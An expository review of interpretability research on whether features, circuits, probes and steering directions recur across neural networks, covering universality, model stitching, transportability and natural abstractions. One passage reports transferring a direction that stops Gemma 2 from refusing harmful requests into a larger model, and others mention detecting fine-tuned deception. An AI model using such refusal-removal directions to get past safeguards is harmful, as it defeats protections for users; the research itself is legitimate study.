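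The skulls show that two networks can give the same output for every input and still be organised very differently, but they are weaker evidence about how often this happens. People chose the bred network's ancestors over many generations, which favoured networks that produce appealing variants when they change. The trained network only had to reproduce one picture, and nothing in that task rewarded using one mechanism for both sides. Training a network on many tasks might do more to favour reusing its parts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. They mention that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. That suggests the model didn't have a single general method for adding, but GPT-3 is an old model, and we can't tell from a wrong answer which mechanism produced it.

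The two skull networks also show why matching outputs is too coarse a standard for deciding whether networks have learned the same algorithm. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as equivalent in what we observe but not under intervention. Further training is one kind of intervention, and *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links the kind of organisation found in the bred network to a network's ability to keep what it has learned when it learns something new.

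### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

For most tasks, nobody has a list of candidate algorithms like the clock and the pizza. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, published in March 2026, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

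Nobody can examine every such network, so they sample variants of each network, made by changing parts that don't affect the task. These changes should leave the algorithm as it was. Then they compare the activations of one variant with those of a second variant of the same network, and with those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as close if weighted sums can convert each into the other with little error. The other network should be closer than the second variant about half the time if the two networks use the same algorithm, and almost never if they use different ones.

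Each round makes this comparison once from each network's side. If the network's own variant is closer $s$ times in $n$ rounds, the score, called congruity, is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

There are 200 comparisons in 100 rounds. Congruity is 1 if a network's own variant is closer in 100 comparisons, 0.8 if it is closer in 120, and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method can therefore detect that two algorithms are related but not identical,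 which a yes-or-no test would miss.

They then compared language models on the task of working out who received something, as in the mango sentence. Earlier researchers had found that Pythia models of different sizes share one circuit and GPT-2 models share another. Congruity scores fit this grouping, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this is right, researchers could work out how the Pythia model with 160 million parameters does this task and apply the explanation to the one with 2.8 billion. A few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

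The method can also compare tasks. GPT-2's activations when it predicts the next word had a congruity of 0.48 with its activations when it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was higher when the next item was a closing bracket or end-of-sentence punctuation, which depend more on grammar than on meaning.

These results depend on how the variants are made. To change only the parts that don't matter, researchers must already know which parts do, and different methods of finding circuits often disagree about that. A variant also keeps most of the original network's weights, so it may resemble the original more than an independently trained network does, for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The models in each family have similar designs and training, which could explain some of the agreement within families.

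Modular addition would be a good test of this. Two networks with different seeds might both use the algorithm that McCracken and colleagues describe, but with different frequencies. No weighted sum of waves at one set of frequencies can reproduce a wave at a frequency outside that set. Each network's variants would keep its frequencies, so congruity would probably be low, and the method would classify the two algorithms as different. The method doesn't require anyone to write an algorithm down, but its level of description still depends on which changes it allows when making variants and which conversions it allows when comparing them.

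## Do findings about one model hold in another?

Researchers studying networks that recognise photographs or write text have mostly asked whether a feature found in one network also appears in others. This is a simpler question than whether two networks run the same algorithm.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. They called this universality, and it was one of three claims on which they hoped to base a science of neural networks. Their evidence came from vision models. Every serious one they had examined closely contained curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. They also kept finding high–low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. These help locate an object against a blurred background.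 Both kinds appeared in networks with quite different designs, and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. One problem was that two features can respond to many of the same pictures, as detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies would. Another was that simple features such as curves might be the exception. They wanted someone to characterise several features thoroughly, then show that the same features form in many models and that the same weights connect them.

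Four of the illustrated networks had both kinds of detector. Even if those four had been a random sample of all vision networks, just over half of all networks could still lack these detectors. If only 47 per cent had them, all four networks in a random sample would have them about one time in twenty ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). But the four were well-known networks that had mostly learned from the same collection of photographs, so they were not a random sample.

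"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" compares universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models, to a question in biology. If every species had cells made of completely different parts, biologists would probably study a few important species and give up on a general science of cells. If universality is mostly false, interpretability researchers would likewise have to study a few important models and hope that companies stop replacing them every year.

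### How many features match?

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained copies of an image network from different random seeds and paired neurons whose activity rose and fell together. Some neurons had a close match in every copy, while others had none. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues searched a mix of vision models, including classifiers and image generators, for neurons in different models that respond to the same regions of the same images, which they called Rosetta neurons. Such a search can show that very different models have some features in common, but not what share of all features these are.

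The best-known early figure for language models comes from Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who compared every neuron in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. They reported in 2024 that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had consistent counterparts across the models. Networks often spread a feature over many neurons, so this low figure may show only that neurons are the wrong thing to match.

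Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched SAE features instead. They ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly. This gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor, so they removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar marks, pairs whose strongest examples had no word in common, and pairs in which several features shared one partner. About 20 per cent of pairs typically survived, but only 7 per cent did when they compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B.

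We can't read 20 per cent as the share of universal features. The filter removes features for commas, which two language models very probably share. Two dictionaries trained on the same network with different seeds can also differ in more than half of their features, so some of the mismatch between models probably comes from the dictionaries.

Lan and colleagues then tested whether the two models arranged the surviving features alike. For middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, a similarity score that allows for rotation and stretching was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they shuffled the pairs. A stricter score based on the distances between features was only 0.195, though that was still far above chance. The filter selected pairs by the words they responded to, not their arrangement, so it can't easily explain this agreement. Some topics matched better than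 others. In two Pythia models, features for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. In two generations of Gemma, features for countries scored 0.39, which wasn't clearly better than the 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

A more recent approach trains one dictionary for several models at once. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does this for three vision models trained in different ways: SigLIP on images with captions, DINOv2 on images alone, and a classifier on labelled photographs. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the list $z$ of how active each dictionary entry is. During training, the system encodes one model's activation as $z$ and must reconstruct all three models' activations from it. This pushes each entry towards the same meaning in every model.

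The list explained 59 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's activations when it came from that same model, and 25 to 45 per cent when it came from a different one. So these models share a substantial part, but far from all, of what they represent. The shared entries included colours, bolts, dogs' faces and the faces of animals in groups. Entries that all three models used tended to matter more for reconstruction, although the training objective encourages this by rewarding entries that help with every model.

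Thasarathan and colleagues also found features in DINOv2 that the other two models lacked. Some shared entries were missing from dictionaries trained on one model at a time. Joint training may have found features that separate training missed, or it may have produced compromises that don't correspond to a unit in any of the models.

Whether components in two models match also depends on which aspect of them has to be the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five: what the component does, where it is in the network, when it forms during training, how it connects to other components, and which region of weight space it occupies. A component's number within its layer is arbitrary, because nothing in training favours one position over another.

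Trott tested two of these with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Some heads attend mostly to the word just before the current one. Trott measured how much of each head's attention went to that word, using nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. The timing was very regular. Strong examples emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion words and word fragments, and a single curve explained 95 per cent of the variation across all seeds and sizes. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions in the model varied much more, so a researcher could use one Pythia model to predict when such a head will form in another with more confidence than where. All these models learned from the same data, so the regularity may not extend to other model families.

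### Recurrence and transfer

A feature recurs if two networks develop it independently. A finding transfers if something researchers made for one network, such as a probe, also works in another. Transfer is what would save a company work, but it also depends on a good translation between the two networks.

To build one, researchers usually run the same texts through models $A$ and $B$ and fit a linear map between their activations:

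$$h_B \approx M h_A + b.$$

Suppose they have a steering direction $\delta$ for $A$, meaning a direction they add to its activations to change its behaviour. Because $\delta$ is a change in an activation, the constant $b$ cancels and the direction to add in $B$ is $M\delta$. A probe works differently. Its weights $w$ turn one of $A$'s activations into a score, so to use it on $B$, we first have to translate $B$'s activations back into $A$'s with a second map, $h_A \approx N h_B + c$. Then

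$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top N h_B + w^\top c = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + \text{constant},$$

and the probe for $B$ is $N^\top w$.

These rules can give different directions even when both models contain the same information. Suppose $A$ stores a picture's colour and shape as $(C, S)$, while $B$ stores them as $(C+S,\ S)$. In $A$, the direction $(1, 0)$ both reads the colour and changes it. To read the colour in $B$, we subtract the second number from the first, so the probe is $(1, -1)$. To increase $C$ by one without changing $S$, we add $(1, 0)$. If we added the probe's direction instead, $C$ would rise by two and $S$ would fall by one.

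Successful transfer is therefore evidence that $B$ contains the information in a form that a linear map can reach, but it is weak evidence about which features are natural to either network. If directions for "blue" and "triangle" both transfer, so does every weighted sum of them, because $M(\alpha\delta_1 + \beta\delta_2) = \alpha M\delta_1 + \beta M\delta_2$. A dictionary of nine directions, one for each combination of colour and shape, would transfer as well as a dictionary of six, with one for each colour and one for each shape.

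### Models in the same family

The easiest case is two sizes of one model, which usually share training data and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into words and fragments). Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted linear maps between two sizes each of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They trained the maps in both directions together, so that mapping an activation from the smaller model to the larger one and back would return roughly the original.

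These maps can turn an SAE for the small model into one for the large model. The new SAE maps the large model's activation into the small model's space, applies the old dictionary and maps the result back. It did better than a random dictionary but clearly worse than one trained on the large model, and in Gemma it left as much as 42 per cent of the variation unexplained. One reason is that a dictionary from a model with 2,304 values per activation can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. The new SAE was still a good starting point for further training, and in Pythia it reduced the computation needed to reach a high level of accuracy by 30 to 50 per cent.

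Probes did better. A probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on activations translated from the larger model as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering was less predictable. Chen and colleagues took directions that make one Gemma model answer in a particular European language and transferred them to another. Most worked either almost as well as the receiving model's own direction or hardly at all. Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better, while directions for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

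They also compared two kinds of feature in GPT-2. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, stay active when someone rewrites a sentence about apples and pears as one about cats and dogs, but semantic features, such as one for food, don't. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. Larger models may use their extra capacity mainly for more specific meanings, which a smaller model's dictionary couldn't contain. A feature can evidently also keep its old role and acquire another. One that made an attention head less active in the small model did the same to a head in the larger one, but also made another head more active.

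Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, explain such results by supposing that models trained on the same data each represent part of one larger set of features. If two models activate the same features equally strongly, a linear map connects their representations. The researchers took a direction that stops Gemma 2 2B from refusing harmful requests and mapped it into the 9B model. It worked about as well as a direction learned in that model. They had fitted the map on general text and chat conversations, not on the refusals themselves. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map without activations by matching the lists of numbers that two models use to score each possible next word. Steering directions from smaller Llama 3 models then had similar effects in the 8B model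 in most cases. But Bello and colleagues mention a study from the same period that got mixed or negative results with linear maps.

Two models are more closely related when one is made by fine-tuning the other, which means training it further. A chat model begins with all the parameters of its base model, so a researcher can often apply the base model's dictionary to it without any map. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that this usually works. It is least useful for anything the model learned during fine-tuning, because the dictionary was trained before then. Someone who suspects that fine-tuning taught a model to deceive would need to look for new features.

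### Models from different families

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (November 2026) tested transfer between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from three different companies. They fitted maps between the models on 12,800 pieces of neutral Wikipedia text, without labels for the concepts they meant to transfer. They then carried probes and steering directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment from each model to each of the other two, for twelve cases in total.

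A probe's score was how often it ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so guessing would score 50 per cent. If the receiving model's own probe scored 97 per cent and the carried probe scored 90, the carried probe would keep 40 of the 47 points above chance, or 85 per cent. Carried probes kept between 81 and 91 per cent of the points above chance in all twelve cases. Carried steering directions had between 44 and 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own direction, and did worse than the probes in eleven of the twelve cases.

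The difference between probes and steering is less certain than these figures suggest. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count at least 80 per cent as strong sharing and less than 50 per cent as weak, and by those rules nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive. The original probes were nearly perfect, which makes it easy for carried probes to keep a high percentage. On a scale that corrects for this, carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, and they kept more than steering did in nine cases. The maps were also less accurate on texts about the two concepts than on neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

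Even within one model, the best probe did not give the best direction for steering. For truthfulness, the probe was compared with a simpler direction, the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. When both directions disturbed unrelated text equally, adding the probe's direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of adding the simpler one. We would expect this if models mix their variables in the way that $B$ mixes colour and shape. A detector that transfers to another model may therefore not provide a way to control the behaviour it detects.

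Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared models by how their activations affect their output. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. Steering a model towards one word also has side effects on others. For example, steering towards "dog" should make "puppy" more likely and have little effect on "carburetor". In 56 transfers between models from different families, the side effects of a transferred direction had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own direction at middle layers. The best linear map reached 0.85, and the correlation was about zero when they shuffled the words.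 Part of this agreement comes from the vectors that models use to score words at the final step, since a linear map fitted only to those vectors reached 0.68.

The same method can transfer directions from a language model to a model that processes images. Murphy and Brostow gave a small version of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, two copies of a dog photograph side by side. They took the direction for "elephant" minus "dog" from a language model and added it to one half of the image. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant in that half only. Across many pairs of objects, this worked 92 per cent of the time. But Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, so it could have learned to connect images with words from that training.

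They therefore also tried 19 image classifiers trained without text. Directions transferred both ways between every classifier and each of 23 language models, but the effects were only 20 to 23 per cent as large as those of the receiving model's own directions. About two-thirds of the effect on the classifiers was common to related categories, so a direction for one breed of dog would mostly have promoted dogs in general. This fits the evidence from nearest neighbours that image and text models represent broad categories more similarly than details.

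These classifiers had still learned from human categories, because people chose the 1,000 labels and sorted the photographs. The method failed for DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images. It also failed for the image half of models trained on captions, once Murphy and Brostow removed what the text half could explain. The pattern suggests that shared human labels cause much of the agreement, which would make the agreement poor evidence that the concepts are natural to the world. However, the comparison may be unfair to DINOv2, because it was never trained to name anything and had no output for "dog" until the researchers added one.

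### What justifies the step to a new model?

We can't predict from successful transfers alone whether a finding will hold in the next model. Philosophers of science have discussed the same problem in medicine. To apply a result from rats to people, we need to know that the relevant mechanism is the same in both. But if we already knew how the mechanism works in people, we wouldn't need the study in rats. Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

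Steel's solution was to compare two mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison made by mould on nuts and grain, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. The difference arises mainly at one step, where the mouse's liver neutralises the poison much more effectively. To find out which animal is the better guide to people, researchers can examine that step in human liver cells without tracing the whole disease. Similarly, someone who has found a circuit in a small language model could test its most doubtful step in a larger one. This saves work only if they know roughly where models tend to differ, which studies such as Trott's have only begun to show.

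Trott treats this as a sampling problem. A model results from a design, starting parameters and training data, and nobody knows what a representative sample of such combinations would look like. A large number of comparisons can hide this problem. Murphy and Brostow tested 437 pairs of classifiers and language models, but these involve just 42 models, and the language models come from only five families. If all five families share a design feature, testing many pairs won't reveal it.

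There are three reasons to expect a finding about one model to hold in another. One is that the models learned about the same world. If a concept is natural to the world, any learner that deals with the relevant part of it should come to represent the concept, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorems guarantee this when their conditions hold. This justifies looking for the concept in another model, but it gives no reason to expect the same direction, the same circuit or even a linear representation, so a researcher who relies on it should expect to fit a new probe.

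Another reason to expect a finding to hold in a second model is that the two models had similar training. This resembles Boyd's account of kinds, on which robins resemble one another because they interbreed and share ancestors. Two sizes of Gemma have similar designs and data, and a chat model is made by further training its base model. Shared causes like these support much more specific expectations, even about arbitrary features. If two image networks learned from the same photographs of anglers, both may well recognise fish by the fingers holding them. These expectations hold only while the causes are shared, so a company that changes its data or design can't assume that its old findings still apply.

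The remaining option is to check again in each model. This is necessary if a description is merely convenient, since its success in one model came from its usefulness there. Chirimuuta's view of neuroscience leads to the same advice, because she treats success under controlled conditions as evidence about those conditions. Goodman would add that a record of past checks is evidence about the next model. For example, researchers have found induction heads, which help a model continue a phrase it has already seen in a text, in language models of many sizes. He would consider this record a good reason to expect them in the next model, whatever explains it.

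Researchers can check whether a probe from one model works in a new one without repeating all the original work. Testing it on a few hundred labelled examples takes little effort. This is hardest for rare and serious behaviour such as deception, because a company may have no confirmed examples from the new model.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that researchers can't know whether a claim will carry over until they have said exactly what it is. For example, if changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses requests, that shows an effect under the conditions tested, but not that the same change will work against a new trick for getting past refusals, even in the same model. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed.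 One common pattern was generalising from a single dataset. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

They propose borrowing the theory of transportability, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed to work out when the result of an experiment in one population applies to another. In a simple case, the effect of doing $x$ in the new population, marked with a star, is

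$$P^*(y \mid \text{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid \text{do}(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

Suppose steering makes a model refuse 80 per cent of short harmful requests and 30 per cent of long ones. If half the test requests are short, the overall refusal rate in the test is 55 per cent. If only a quarter of real users' harmful requests are short, the expected rate is $0.25 \times 80 + 0.75 \times 30$, or about 43 per cent.

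The formula works well when the users change, because the model still responds to each type of request in the same way. To apply it to a different model, we would have to assume that the 80 and the 30 still hold. We don't know whether they do, and although the theory identifies this assumption, it can't provide evidence for it.

Joshi and colleagues also point out that how closely two models must match depends on how a finding will be used. A linear probe still works after any reversible linear remixing of the activations, as long as its weights change to match. Steering requires finding the right subspace for a concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding the individual components. This could help explain why probes have transferred between models better than steering directions have. The explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and measures,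 and none was designed to test it.

### Do researchers only notice the matches?

Much of the evidence for universality began with features that people recognised. Researchers can easily spot an edge or curve detector in a second network because they already know what one looks like. Olah and colleagues also described a neuron that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, a combination nobody would think to look for elsewhere. If every network had its own odd combinations, comparing networks only by their recognisable features would still make them look alike.

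Later methods select in less obvious ways. Lan and colleagues kept only pairs of features whose strongest examples shared a word, which raised their similarity scores considerably. Murphy and Brostow used only words that all five families of language model treat as a single unit, and about a third of the 40,000 most common English words qualified. Sadeghi and Becker chose truthfulness and sentiment, which people care about and write about constantly. Each choice is reasonable, but together they favour concepts that models are likely to share.

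Several of these studies also include safeguards against overstating agreement between models. Gurnee and colleagues compared all the neurons and reported that few matched, a result that is hard to attribute to noticing only successes. Shuffling pairs and words shows how much agreement a method would report by chance. Testing the map on words not used to fit it prevents researchers from keeping only the translations that worked. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their thresholds beforehand, so they had to report nine inconclusive cases that a looser reading might have counted as successes.

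A successful prediction about a new kind of system is even harder to explain by selection. Olah and colleagues wrote that if artificial networks led biologists to an unknown feature in the brain, this would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and that high–low frequency detectors might be such a feature. In 2023, Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported neurons in the visual cortex of mice that respond to one kind of texture beside another, often at boundaries where the fineness of detail changes. The artificial detectors respond to something close to this. This single success with a simple visual feature provides little evidence about concepts such as truthfulness.

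Selection can also hide matches. If a dictionary splits a shared feature differently in each model, a count of matching entries will be too low. So the counts could be too high or too low, and the size of the error probably depends on the kind of feature. The hardest features to count are those in one model that people have no word for, because no list of concepts written in advance will include them. Thasarathan and colleagues could find features peculiar to DINOv2 because they started from the models' activations and looked for both shared and unshared features.

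## What tests would tell a natural abstraction from a convenient one?

Several explanations predict the same matches between models' features, so counting those matches better would not show which explanation is right. To choose between them, researchers have to make a change whose effect the explanations predict differently. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a concept, such as "oak", that researchers have already found in one network.

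| What changes | Natural to the world | Copied from human data | Natural to one network only | Merely convenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Recurs | Recurs | May disappear | No firm prediction |
| Interpretability method | Sound methods detect it | Sound methods detect it | Sound methods find the same part | A rival description works as well |
| Architecture | Recurs | Recurs | May disappear | No firm prediction |
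| Training data | Recurs if the data cover oaks | Disappears without human words or labels | May disappear | No firm prediction |
| Training objective | Recurs if the goal rewards broad ability | Recurs if the goal still involves human words or labels | May disappear | No firm prediction |
| Senses | Recurs if the new senses can tell oaks apart | Disappears without human words or labels | May disappear | No firm prediction |
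| Capability | Recurs more reliably | May fade as models outgrow human categories | No clear trend | No firm prediction |

Someone who says that "oak" is natural to the world makes the most predictions that could fail. If a capable network trained on plenty of forest data had no representation of oaks, that would count against the claim. Harwood, who thinks that learners share abstractions because they are alike, would expect such cases whenever the objective or the senses change enough. But "merely convenient" implies only that some rival description works equally well, so no result from changing the seed or architecture can count against it. Researchers can only pick a particular rival description and look for an experiment in which it fails.

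### Agreement between models with the same data

Suppose researchers have found "oak" in one language model and then find it in a second. The concept could be natural to the world, or both models could have copied it from human writing. To see how little the second finding helps, take some invented figures. If the concept is natural, the second model has it 95 per cent of the time. If it comes from human writing, the second model has it 90 per cent of the time, because it read much the same text. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now give the first a probability of

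$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90}\approx 0.51.$$

Finding "oak" in ten more language models would hardly change this, because the same text could explain all ten.

Suppose instead that the second network learned from forest video without any text or labels. It might have a 70 per cent chance of containing the concept if oaks are a natural category, and a 10 per cent chance if they aren't (again, invented figures). Finding the concept there would raise the probability that oaks are a natural category from 0.50 to about 0.88. In the second language model, failing to find the concept would be more informative than finding it, because failure would lower the probability to $0.05/(0.05+0.10)$, or 0.33.

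Training on shared data makes networks more alike. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports experiments that varied how many training examples two models shared, while keeping the amount of data, the task and the design the same. With a few exceptions among one type of small network, similarity rose steadily with the overlap, even on test data unlike the training data. Giving the models more tasks in common also raised similarity, and increasing both kinds of overlap had the strongest effect.

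The most useful result of such an experiment is how much more similar than chance two models are when they share no training examples. That similarity could come from the world itself, but it could also come from human habits, since two separate collections of photographs both show what people like to photograph.

Comparisons of existing models are harder to interpret because the models differ in many ways at once. Bangachev and colleagues tried to separate the causes statistically, using 435 pairs of models drawn from a set of 30. Pairs were more alike when both models had seen a lot of data, and two text models were much more alike than a text model and an image model. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which training data and objectives mattered a great deal to how closely models matched people, while architecture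 and size mattered very little. These results suggest that researchers should vary the data and the objective first, whereas many studies of universality have varied only the seed or the size.

### What the controls rule out

Shuffling the items shows how much agreement arises by chance, and testing networks with random weights shows how much arises without learning. Tests with random networks have already changed how researchers interpret some results. For example, larger language models' activations predict how long people look at each word better than smaller models' activations do. According to *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), this is largely because the larger models' activations contain more numbers, and untrained networks of the same size achieve much of the same accuracy.

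Neither control removes the effect of shared data, so a third control would vary the data itself. Researchers could train some networks on pictures in which colour and shape vary independently, and others on pictures in which every triangle is blue, every circle red and every square green. If only the first group developed separate directions for colour and shape, the separation would come from the structure of the pictures. If both groups did, the networks' design would be the more likely cause.

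### Looking for natural latents directly

Wentworth planned to test his hypothesis on simulated worlds. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he divides it into three claims and matches an experiment to each:

- A small summary captures everything about a system that matters far away. To test this, simulate a physical system in detail and measure how much information travels far.
- These summaries are the concepts people use. Check whether the same simulation produces things that people recognise.
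- Many kinds of mind learn them. Train networks in an environment with known abstractions, then look for those abstractions inside the networks.

After six months he hadn't been able to run these experiments, partly because they required too much computation. If a chair consists of 20 patches of wood and each patch can be in ten states, a full table of probabilities has $10^{20}$ entries. He had hoped to approximate complicated systems with simple linear ones, one small region at a time, but chaos erases most information over time, and nobody can tell from a small region which information will be lost.

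The later theorems about natural latents suggest a more manageable procedure. Researchers would choose two parts of a dataset, propose a latent, and measure how far it falls short of mediation and redundancy. If both errors were small, they would train networks with different designs and training goals, without labelling the latent. They would then look for the latent in each network with a simple decoder, and change it to see whether the network uses it. If capable networks lacked the latent or didn't use it, that would count against Wentworth's hypothesis. If the networks instead agreed closely on variables that fail both conditions, natural latents would be the wrong explanation for their agreement.

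In online comments, Wentworth has described two small experiments he ran. In the first, which used a network that classifies handwritten digits, a handful of wrong or borderline answers dominated the results, and the effect he was looking for contributed little. The second used networks that generate images. He calculated how each part of a picture would change if he slightly changed the numbers the network started from. When two networks trained on the same data produced nearly the same picture, the ways it could vary were roughly the same in both. Separate patches of a picture depended on the same few directions of change and were otherwise nearly independent, as the hypothesis predicts.

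He called this rough testing and said it didn't reveal much about the networks' insides. Another commenter suggested this was because networks with very different insides can behave alike on ordinary data. Both networks had also learned from the same images.

The claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set needs a separate test. Researchers could train many networks to predict how gears behave and find the mixture of speed and temperature that each one tracks. With both quantities on the same scale, each mixture is a direction on a plane, with pure speed along one axis and pure temperature along the other. If all directions were equally likely, about 22 per cent of networks would fall within 10 degrees of an axis. All five networks in a study would do so about once in 1,800 studies, so even a study that small could rule out that possibility.

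Concepts can come from a discrete set without being natural to the world. Networks that do modular addition, for example, use frequencies from a discrete set, but which ones they use is arbitrary. Wentworth's claim also requires different networks to learn the same concepts.

### Predictions made in advance

Researchers who explain a network's features after examining it can usually find some explanation that fits. They can avoid this by predicting, before they examine a new network, which features it will contain and some that it should lack. Predictions calculated from the structure of the environment are less likely to be right by accident than predictions based on earlier language models, which may succeed because the new model was trained on the same text.

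*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives from theory how strongly a simple network will represent properties such as shape and colour in a linear form. It then tests the predictions on small image networks that break many of the theory's assumptions. The images varied in shape and colour, while other details such as size and background changed at random. Across 20 seeds, as the theory predicted, networks that started with larger weights represented shape and colour less linearly, and deeper networks represented them more linearly.

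The pictures always came from the same simulated world, so the differences came from the engineers' choices. This is evidence against the idea that the world alone determines how a network represents a concept, but not against the weaker claim that every successful network contains information about shape and colour.

A better way to choose between two descriptions of a network is to test their predictions about new interventions. Suppose researchers measure how the activation changes between a red circle and a blue circle, then add that change to the activation for a red triangle. If the network represents colour and shape separately, the result is the activation for a blue triangle. In the template matcher, the change affects only the two circle neurons, so the network can't output "blue triangle". Either result rules out one of the two descriptions. A sceptic can still suggest that a third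 description would have passed, but must specify that description.

### Chess concepts from outside human play

A learner that never saw human data avoids much of the problem of shared data. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Earlier researchers had found human chess concepts in its activations, which is better evidence of convergence than the same finding in a language model would be. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

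They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it considered and rejected. For each concept they looked for a direction $v$ with as few large entries as possible, such that

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the activation in the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the activation in a rejected one. To check that such directions affect play, they found some for known human themes and added them to AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on the same theme, and the directions that best fitted unseen positions helped most.

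Schut and colleagues used two filters to narrow their list of new concepts. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if it was easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

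Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the last improvement represents just one more puzzle solved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 after.

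The experiment had no group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions instead, so the grandmasters may have improved because they learned AlphaZero's general style or because the second set of puzzles was easier. If they did learn the concepts, the result supports Wentworth's expectation that a general-purpose mind can pick up a natural concept from a few examples. It gives little evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the filters had discarded nearly all of them.

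The same result also gives Harwood some support, because people had studied chess for centuries without settling on these ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest that goals and constraints explain the difference. AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and has no reason to win quickly, while people get tired and often choose a safe move or one that will confuse a human opponent.

### Comparing networks with brains

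Researchers also compare networks with brains, which didn't learn from the networks' training data. They usually show the same images to a network and a monkey while electrodes record from the monkey's visual system. They then fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to each recording, using most of the images, and test how well it predicts the responses to the rest.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) identifies dimensions that recur across vision models with different designs, objectives and training data. Models with more of these shared dimensions better predicted activity in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects (a correlation of 0.74), and human judgements of objects (0.76). This is among the better evidence that some visual concepts are natural, since monkeys don't learn to see from labelled photographs.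 But a weighted sum of a model's features can predict brain activity whenever the information is present in a suitable form, so good predictions don't show that the network and the brain divide the information into the same parts. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) likewise warns that the best-fitting model may not be the right one.

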